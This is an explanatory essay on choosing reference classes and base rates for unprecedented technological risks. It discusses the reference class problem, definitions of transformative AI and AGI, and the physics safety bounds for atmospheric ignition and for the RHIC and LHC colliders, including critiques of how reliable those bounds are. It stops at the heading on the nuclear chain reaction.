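# Choosing reference classes for unprecedented technological risks when no physical theory bounds them

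## Reference classes, base rates and risks without precedent

Anyone who plans for a disaster from a technology that has never existed has to estimate its probability. For familiar dangers, forecasters usually start by counting past cases. An insurer estimating the chance that a house will burn down this year looks up how many similar houses burned down in earlier years. Those houses form a *reference class*, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the current one, and the share that burned is the *base rate*. Predicting a case from such a record instead of from its own details is called *reference-class forecasting*, which is also what "outside view" originally meant. A technology that nobody has built has no record, so the forecaster has to use the record of something else, and the estimate can depend heavily on which record they choose.

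There is usually some evidence about the particular case as well, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for adding it to a base rate. The forecaster begins with a *prior*, the probability held before taking the new evidence into account. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

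odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 in 100 chemical plants of some type has a serious accident in its first ten years, and that an inspector finds a faulty valve in a new one. Inspectors had found the same fault in 60% of the plants that later had an accident and in 10% of those that didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 6 to 99, a probability of about 5.7%. Equivalently, among 10,000 plants, 60 of the 100 that have accidents have the fault, and so do 990 of the 9,900 that don't, so 60 of the 1,050 faulty plants have accidents. If the forecaster had started from a different class, in which 1 in 10 plants had an accident, and kept the same likelihood ratio, the probability after finding the fault would be 40%. That estimate is about seven times higher only because the forecaster chose a different class.

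### One person in several classes

The Victorian logician John Venn saw that logic alone cannot settle the choice of reference class. He imagined a man called John Smith and asked whether Smith would live another year. Using made-up figures, Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive the year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes and to any number of others, since every attribute he has puts him in one, and nothing about him determines which class is the right one. The three figures are consistent because each describes a different class, but a problem arises when someone wants a single number for Smith. Philosophers now call this the *reference class problem*.

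Venn thought the problem mild where one class lies inside another, as with thirty-year-old men and all men, because the narrower class is then the natural choice. He thought it worse where two classes only overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. In deciding whether Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, should go, most people would give more weight to the state of his lungs than to his place of birth. Venn pointed out that this relies on medical knowledge that the two statistics don't contain. The statistics alone are consistent with nearly all English people with tuberculosis dying there, or with nearly all of them recovering.

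The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that every probability is ultimately a frequency within some class. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of a 1938 book, he considered a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. He advised using "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics", here forty-year-old men with tuberculosis. A careful doctor will narrow the class further by taking an X-ray. Narrowing it to patients whose names begin with the same letter is unnecessary because that doesn't change the death rate.

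Reichenbach defended the advice by counting successful predictions. If an event happens in half the cases in a class, a person who always bets on it is right 50% of the time. If the class splits into equal halves, and the event happens in 25% of cases in one half and 75% in the other, the person can bet against it in the first and for it in the second, and be right 75% of the time. Finer classes therefore make bets more accurate, provided the rates within them are known.

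That proviso makes the advice hard to follow, because each added detail makes the remaining cases more like the one in question but also leaves fewer of them. The typical sampling error of a rate p estimated from n independent cases is √(p(1−p)/n). For a true rate of 10%, the error is about one percentage point with a thousand cases and more than nine with ten cases, nearly as large as the rate. Venn's own rule was to keep widening the class until the loss in similarity outweighs the gain in numbers. He offered no common unit for comparing the two, so where to stop remains a matter of judgement.

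The advice also doesn't settle the Madeira case, where good figures exist for two overlapping classes but not for the people in both. The common view, following Reichenbach, is that nobody can draw a conclusion until someone collects the missing figures. But Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that a forecaster can often reach a reasonable estimate for a class more specific than either. Thorn's method requires accurate frequencies for both classes, though, and a forecaster of new technology may not have them for even one.

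### Other accounts of probability

The reference class problem arises for Reichenbach's idea that probabilities are frequencies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the rival accounts of probability have versions of the same problem.

The classical account, which goes back to Laplace, defines a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided into cases. If the cases are "disaster" and "no disaster", the probability of disaster is a half, but if "no disaster" is split into three kinds of harmless outcome, it is a quarter. The logical account treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence. "Smith is English" supports one forecast and "Smith is consumptive" another. The propensity account treats probability as the tendency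 of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, but Smith's stay in Madeira is an instance of many kinds of set-up, and their tendencies may differ.

That leaves the subjectivist account, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. If the account requires those beliefs to match known frequencies, it must also specify which frequencies, which is the reference class problem again. A subjectivist can avoid the problem by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories. He objects that they permit almost any probability for Smith's survival and leave it unclear why anyone should act on it.

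Hájek solves half of the problem by treating all probability as conditional. Smith then has no unconditional chance of dying, only a chance given that he is English, another given that he is consumptive, and so on. We no longer have to ask which of these is the real one, but we still have to decide which to rely on when booking the passage. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) follows Hájek in arguing that deciding whether a probability is a degree of belief or a physical tendency does not help with an individual case until someone has worked out which objective facts should constrain the belief.

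### Many forecasts and a single one

In 2025 Roth and Tolbert showed that the reference class problem shrinks when a forecaster makes many predictions of the same kind. Their example is a hospital with two statistical models, each of which gives every patient a probability of returning within twelve weeks. Both models match the records for every group of patients anyone has checked, but they often disagree about individuals.

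The hospital can use the disagreement to improve the models. It groups the patients for whom the first model's figure is well above the second's, and separately those for whom it is well below. If the models disagree often, at least one of these groups is large. If the first model predicts an average return rate of 30% in that group and the second predicts 20%, at least one model must be off by five points or more, whatever the true rate is. The hospital can find out which by counting how many of these patients returned. Correcting that model on that group lowers its total error. The hospital then repeats the step with the corrected models. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the process eventually ends with two models that rarely differ by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that it would take roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records to bring two fairly accurate models to within five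 percentage points of each other on 95% of patients.

The paper states explicitly that this does not remove the problem for a single prediction. The method counts outcomes in the group where the forecasts conflict, so it requires such a group. Two people who disagree about the risk of disaster from a new technology cannot check the outcomes in 34,000 earlier worlds where someone built it.

### What "unprecedented" means

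Technologies are unprecedented to different degrees, depending on how far a forecaster has to widen the reference class before it contains enough cases to count. Every new aircraft model is unprecedented in the sense that nobody has built it before, but this doesn't trouble insurers, because the model closely resembles thousands of aircraft with known accident records. For a machine that could do most human work, the class has to be much wider. It might include earlier machines or earlier economic upheavals, which resemble the new machine in only a few respects. The claim that AI risk has no reference class at all places it at the far end of this scale.

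Venn doubted that anyone reaches that end, since even a strange event falls under some accepted generalisation. He was equally doubtful about treating one observed case as a guide. The economist William Stanley Jevons had held that a person who sees a shark for the first time, with a pilot fish beside it, should give odds of 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. Venn asked what would count as the same thing happening again, such as whether the pilot fish has to swim at the same distance, or whether the ocean, the season and the species of shark matter. Nobody can tell from one observation which features define the class.

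Reichenbach was more hopeful about events that happen once. A person makes many decisions under uncertainty in a lifetime, and they form a long series even if no two are alike, so a policy of backing the more probable outcome still does well across the series. He also thought that the probability of war in the coming year could in principle be obtained from statistics on wars and the social conditions around them, and that only the state of knowledge prevented this. The argument about the series is a good reason to act on a probability once one has it, but it helps much less in finding the probability, because the series contains every sort of decision and its overall success rate is weak evidence about any one of them.

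In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered the possibility that AI could change civilisation as much as farming or industry did. He thought it a mistake to dismiss such a change as unprecedented, since two have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. That is a fair answer to the claim that such changes never happen. But this reference class has only two members, both selected for their enormous effects, and neither involves AI. It also gives the frequency of great transitions rather than of disasters.

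### Three questions and two targets

A forecast of disaster from a new technology combines answers to three questions: whether the thing can exist, when somebody will build it, and whether it will then do the harm that people fear. The probability of disaster by a given date is a product:

P(can exist) × P(built by the date, if it can exist) × P(does the harm, if built)

A forecaster who puts these three probabilities at 90%, 50% and 10% multiplies them to get 4.5%. Strictly, the third covers only harm done by the same date, and a machine finished a week earlier would have had little time to do any. The factors should be kept separate because different evidence bears on each. A physical theory may rule a device out, and the lack of such a theory affects only the first factor. Records of past research efforts bear on the second. Evidence for the third comes from cases in which people already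 had a powerful technology, whether or not it went wrong.

Karnofsky kept to this separation. In the essay, he argues that very powerful AI is possible in principle, gives a probability of at least 10% that it would arrive within twenty years, and defers discussion of its dangers. A reader who took the 10% for a probability of catastrophe would have omitted the third factor.

The target of that estimate was *transformative AI*, which Karnofsky defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Open Philanthropy later stressed how much bigger this is than what people usually mean by a "transformative technology". Because the definition is rough, Karnofsky added three more specific descriptions, any one of which would probably be enough:

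- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of its wages, at about the cost of human labour.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

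Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a program or programs able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. The full version of the study, Open Philanthropy's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, counts both a single agent and a collection of narrower systems working together as AGI.

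Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world and AGI by what it can do, so either could in principle exist without the other. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did while being very bad at most other jobs, which would make it transformative AI but not AGI. An AGI that its owners never used would not be transformative, though Karnofsky expected that anything with such broad abilities probably would be.

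Usage is less consistent than this. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies have all promoted their own interpretations of AGI, and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". He would consider the threshold reached when AI could get itself hired for half of all jobs, weighted by money, without the employer knowing what it was. This is a test of ability, close to Karnofsky's second description. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasters often define transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or as the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. Those two could happen years apart. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already described all the existing definitions as somewhat ambiguous, including those that refer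 to "radical" changes to society without specifying what counts as radical.

The choice of reference class depends on how the forecast event is defined. Someone forecasting AGI can look at how long researchers took to reach other ambitious goals, while someone forecasting transformative AI can also count past economic transformations, whatever caused them. Using a probability estimated for one event to forecast the other requires a further argument about how likely AGI is to transform the economy, or how likely AGI is to be the cause if the economy is transformed.

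## Checking whether theory or observation rules the outcome out

If any one of those three probabilities is almost zero, so is the probability of disaster, and a forecaster doesn't need to choose a reference class. The first step is therefore to look for a *bound*, an argument from theory or observation that an outcome's probability is below a stated level. Physicists have worked out detailed bounds for two feared disasters, a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere and a particle collider destroying the Earth. In both cases people were already building the machine, so the bound applied to the third probability, that the machine would do the harm.

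### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the concern that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start this reaction, which could then spread through the whole atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*, 2024). The best-known answer is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed at the Los Alamos laboratory in August 1946. People usually call it LA-602, its catalogue number.

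Burning air can ignite the air next to it only if its fusion reactions produce energy faster than the energy escapes. The fusion products share their energy with the surrounding nuclei and electrons, and the hot electrons quickly radiate their share away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy leaves the burning region. The three physicists calculated the rates of energy production and loss at each temperature. If energy is lost faster than it is produced at every temperature, a bomb cannot start a fire that spreads.

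Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. They used a target area equal to the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The closest measurements available, for neutrons striking nitrogen, peaked at about an eighth of a barn. In one version of the calculation they also ignored the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which prevents most slow collisions from causing a reaction. They also considered hydrogen, because a bomb might raise clouds of steam from the ocean, and concluded that it was less dangerous than nitrogen.

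Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the "safety factor", shrinks quickly as the air gets hotter and falls to about 1.6 at around 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. The physicists found this disquieting but gave two reasons why it didn't change the conclusion. Reaching such a temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. In a fireball of that size, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the radiation around them, which the factor of 1.6 doesn't include.

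The factor of 1.6 applies at a temperature far above that around a real bomb, so it is not a real bomb's margin. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946), who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, put the temperature of the air or water around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees. The factor reaches 1.6 at a temperature roughly 100,000 times higher. The centre of an ordinary star is also hotter, at about 20 million degrees, and the reaction between hydrogen and carbon there still takes millions of years to use up the carbon.

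Stars contain all the elements that are common in air and water. If the nuclei of these elements reacted quickly at the temperatures inside stars, the stars would already have burned them. Bethe regarded this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for those temperatures were partly theoretical. The main argument was that the particles around a bomb move with less energy than the particles that physicists routinely studied in the laboratory. Bethe trusted nuclear theory when extending it to lower energies, and would have been much more cautious about higher ones. Even so, the article called for a new check before any test of an improved bomb.

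The conclusion of LA-602 is less confident than its opening. The physicists had modelled the fire as a simple advancing front, and they conceded a distant chance that air could burn in some more complicated way. They called further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

In a 1979 paper, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They also calculated that, for an ocean to burn, it would need about twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as the real one contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set it off. With these figures, a reader can see how far the real world is from the dangerous conditions, which makes the result more informative than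 a bare "impossible".

### Before the first test

The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, thirteen months before the date on LA-602, so the report can't show exactly what the physicists knew when they went ahead.

Bethe described the earlier work in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In 1942, Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe examined the nitrogen reaction and found it "incredibly unlikely". According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe recalled finding unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Teller later gave Konopinski the problem at Los Alamos. In Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Teller credited him with proving that even a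 hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air or the sea.

Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. But Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. The surviving accounts agree that several physicists did calculations before the test and found no danger, but it is less clear how large a margin they found.

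A probability often cited for Trinity comes from a 1959 magazine interview with Compton. According to Kent (2003), *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the writer Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Horgan instead gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

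Bethe rejected the three-in-a-million figure twice. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and in 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since there is no sign that he ever corrected it, but doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced it. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe, nor anything from which to derive one. At most, the figure is evidence of the risk Compton was willing to accept, and a forecaster shouldn't use it as an estimate of the actual risk.

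### Collisions that nature has already produced

Cosmic rays provide evidence about whether a collider could cause a catastrophe. These fast particles from space have been striking planets and stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than a collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have left visible damage. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this reasoning in 1983 against the fear of *vacuum decay*. On that hypothesis, empty space is not in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision could start a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

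The argument became public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The main worry concerned *strangelets*, small lumps of a hypothetical material called strange matter, which contains a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth. The laboratory's own assessment, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded this.

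Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a bound that did not depend on theories of how strangelets form. The usual argument for safety was that the Moon, which has no atmosphere, has survived billions of years of cosmic rays. They noticed that when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, whatever it produces flies on at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up in the next collision. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. The Moon's survival therefore does not rule out a collider producing a strangelet that could destroy the Earth.

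Head-on collisions do also occur in nature, when two cosmic rays meet in space. Dar and colleagues traced what would follow if each such collision had a probability *p* of making a slow strangelet:

1. The strangelets would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars. Over 10 billion years, the gas that goes into one star like the Sun would collect about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them.
2. A single strangelet would be enough to convert the star, releasing so much energy that it would look like a supernova.
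3. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, this would cause about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* explosions a year.
4. Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and they would have noticed if strangelets added half as many again. The explosions must therefore number fewer than 0.0025 a year, which makes *p* less than 10⁻¹⁹.

RHIC planned about 20 billion collisions a year, so the annual risk is below 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁹, or 2 in a billion. The calculation needs no theory of how strangelets form, but it still needs assumptions about how they behave afterwards.

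### Kent's objections to the collider bound

Kent pointed out that the bound doesn't support Dar and colleagues' conclusion that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the annual risk were as high as the bound allows, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in that time would be about 63%. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since the supernova record is equally consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is what current theory implies. Kent tests whether the bound is reassuring by itself by asking whether people would still go ahead if they knew the risk was that high.

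The risk bound for RHIC over its planned ten years is 2 in 100 million. Multiplying that by the 6 billion people then alive gives an expected 120 deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication absurd. Kent defended it by citing British rules on nuclear waste, which require further efforts to reduce a risk until it falls below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applying those rules consistently to the whole population would require a bound well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, about two million times stricter than the one for RHIC. Counting future generations would make it stricter still.

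*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) raises a separate objection, that every bound depends on assumptions as well as data. This objection matters more for forecasting because it applies whatever risk people are willing to accept. Dar and colleagues, for example, assumed that a strangelet survives collisions if it moves at less than a tenth of the speed of light. Their limit on *p* varies with the inverse cube of that speed, so if the true threshold were a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound would be a thousand times weaker.

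They also assumed that strangelets last long enough to reach a star. A strangelet with a lifetime somewhere between a microsecond and a million years could destroy the Earth yet almost never reach a star. Kent did not consider these possibilities likely. But the bound of 2 in a billion depends on the assumptions behind it, and nobody had shown that the chance of their being wrong was anywhere near that small.

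Specialists can easily misjudge such numbers, as the Brookhaven reviewers did with the Moon argument. According to Kent, the first version of their review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after he criticised it, and rested their case on the theoretical arguments instead.

### Only survivors can observe

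The Earth's long history is also weak evidence of how often planets are destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, observed that nobody can live on a planet that has been destroyed. Even if disasters wiped out most planets within a few thousand years, every observer would find that their own planet had survived so far. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the process that produces observers also filters what they can see.

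One remedy is to use objects whose destruction would have left us alive. Neither strangelets nor black holes have consumed any planet from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years, and many stars have survived more than twice as long. These records are free of the effect unless whatever destroyed another planet would also have destroyed the Earth. This test does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it arrived.

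Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed to limit how often vacuum decay could occur. Suppose a disaster sterilises any given region of space at random, on average once every τ years. The share of regions still intact at a time *t* after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, almost all observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that if τ were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed so late. They concluded that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review claimed that nature produces the dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. Using that claim, Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

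Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* disputes both steps. If a hazard destroys planets at a constant rate after they form, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date carries no information about the hazard. The argument works only for hazards that also prevent later planets from forming in the same place. Vacuum decay does this because a region it destroys stays destroyed, but a strangelet that passes through before a solar system exists does not remain there to destroy planets that form later.

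Kent also noted that under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only 10 rather than 1,000. The bound on vacuum decay would then be about one in 10 billion per year. For strangelets and black holes, the evidence has to come from the survival of planets and stars.

Tegmark and Bostrom state that their result does not apply to disasters that become possible only after people develop a particular technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. The argument from nature works only if a natural process matches the experiment in every respect that affects the danger. This is hard to show even for a collision between two gold nuclei, and most new technologies have no such natural counterpart.

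### Black holes and three layers of argument

The next collider to cause alarm was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN started in 2008. Some theories with extra dimensions of space imply that the LHC could make microscopic black holes. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gave three arguments, each designed to hold if the previous one failed.

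The first is that such black holes would decay almost instantly. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes radiate energy, and several later derivations reached the same result in other ways. Decay is also expected on more general grounds, because in quantum mechanics a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it. No known law would prevent a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying.

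Suppose instead that the black holes are stable. Most would carry an electric charge at first, because they form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would make them too. A charged black hole slows down in matter as other charged particles do, so it would stop inside the Earth if its mass were below about 7 TeV (teraelectronvolts, used here as a unit of mass), or inside the Sun if it were heavier. Both bodies have survived for billions of years. The remaining danger is a black hole that loses its charge but does not decay. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allows this, because losing charge depends on quantum principles much like those behind Hawking's radiation.

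The third argument applies even if the LHC makes black holes that do not decay. A neutral black hole from a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth and the Sun, whereas one from the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. A trapped black hole's growth rate depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to consume the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

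Partly on this basis, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) concluded for CERN, in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, that the LHC presented no danger. Their physics is much more thorough than anything written for RHIC, but the way CERN arrived at it raises doubts about how independent the checking was. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the safety case changed. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report then relied on the theory of Hawking radiation. After a prominent physicist questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned the work that led to the three arguments.

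Johnson also notes that people with no connection to such an experiment rarely have the expertise to assess it. Mangano worked at CERN and co-wrote both 2008 papers. Ellis later told a journalist that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion", which may simply reflect how strong he found the cosmic-ray argument. None of this shows that the conclusion is wrong, but it does make the two papers weaker evidence than two independent checks would be.

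### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) sets out the general form of Kent's point about assumptions. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that gives a probability of catastrophe is giving P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, but a forecaster wants P(X), the overall probability of X.

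The two are easy to connect. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, and their probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), and the same holds for "not A". Substituting gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report's argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also only 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound then adds 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

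The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If a report gives a 10% risk, the same second term leaves the answer at about 10.0%. A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than reported, but Ord and colleagues argue that a reported figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so practically any error raises the estimate.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may do better, but the argument of Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that at least one is wrong. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect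 in its safety case, and Kent then found a flaw in their correction.

P(X|not A) is much harder to set. In the example it is 1 in 1,000, but nothing in the report or the formula supports that value, and the total depends heavily on it. If it were 1 in 10, the total would be about 1 in 10,000. If it were one in a million, the total would be 2 in a billion, hardly different from the report's own figure.

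Ord and colleagues used this to argue that the LHC report should not have been the final word. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and the chance that the safety argument was flawed were 1 in 10,000. The probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), would then have to be below about 0.15%, and nobody had given a reason to think that it was. It is fair to ask for a reason, but the lack of one is not evidence that the probability is higher. To estimate P(X|not A), a forecaster has to judge how likely the disaster would seem without the safety argument, using other evidence such as a base rate.

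### How models and theories fail

An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. Ord and colleagues separate these three kinds of error because different checks detect them. They consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable error rate for each simple step of a calculation, given that hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong even when lives are at stake. A second person who repeats the calculation will usually find such an error.

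A model fails when it leaves out something the theory would have covered. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the energy from one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

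The Castle Bravo error bears directly on LA-602 because the same laboratory made it, in the same field, knowing the stakes were high. The yield was roughly two to four times the prediction, which exceeds LA-602's lowest safety factor of 1.6. The comparison is imperfect, since the Castle Bravo designers were making a best guess, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had deliberately exaggerated the danger before they arrived at 1.6. Still, that factor alone would have given little protection against an omission of this size. The large gap between the temperature of real bombs and the dangerous temperature provided much more protection.

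A more careful model doesn't help when the theory behind it fails. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat to calculate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. His calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Checking his arithmetic or building a finer model from the same physics would not have revealed the error.

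The best protection against this kind of failure is a second argument that depends on different theories. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are unsound is at least 1 in 1,000. Adding more arguments that rest on the same assumption can't reduce the chance that all of them are unsound below 1 in 1,000.

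Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers, and the links between the layers partly strengthen it. If the quantum theory behind black hole decay is wrong, the closely related theory of how black holes lose their charge is probably wrong too. Charged black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun shows that those are harmless. The white dwarf argument relies mostly on well-tested physics at larger distances, so it adds protection that the other two arguments don't.

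### Dropping a pencil

If no argument is completely certain, and even a minute probability of losing billions of lives seems too much to risk, then every action seems forbidden. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt, for example, that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world.

Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world. Dropping it therefore seems no more likely to cause a disaster than holding it, and the two tiny probabilities cancel. A collider is different because physicists can describe a chain of events, however improbable, by which switching it on could cause a disaster, and they know of no comparable chain that starts with leaving it off.

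The reply works for the pencil, but it depends heavily on the word "plausible". Somebody has to judge which mechanisms deserve attention, and an inventive enough critic can think of one for almost any experiment. Leaving a technology unbuilt can also be dangerous if it would have helped to prevent some other disaster. The probabilities of disaster with and without the technology then won't cancel neatly, and the forecaster has to estimate both.

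Ord and colleagues also apply their formula to their own reasoning. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in the earlier example becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million. A reader who accepts their two values of 1 in 1,000 should therefore raise the reported figure about a hundredfold, even if that reader thinks their reasoning is probably wrong.

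### What a usable bound must contain

Before relying on a bound, a forecaster should be able to find or supply:

- The exact outcome it covers, and the period, such as one year or the whole life of the machine.
- The ceiling it places on the probability, and how far conditions would have to change before it stopped holding.
- Every assumption behind the ceiling, with a reason to trust each one to the degree that the ceiling requires.
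- For a bound from observation, a natural process that matches the experiment in the respects that affect the danger, and a record that people could have seen even if the disaster were common.
- A probability that the argument is unsound, and a separately justified probability of disaster if it is.
- Checks by people with no stake in the project, and a list of the assumptions that any supporting arguments share.

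## What happened when physics allowed the feared outcome or said nothing

For most feared technologies, nobody can supply a bound that meets those conditions. The forecaster knows only that theory permits the outcome or that no theory covers it. An obvious next step is to look at how earlier inventions in the same position turned out.

### The nuclear chain reaction

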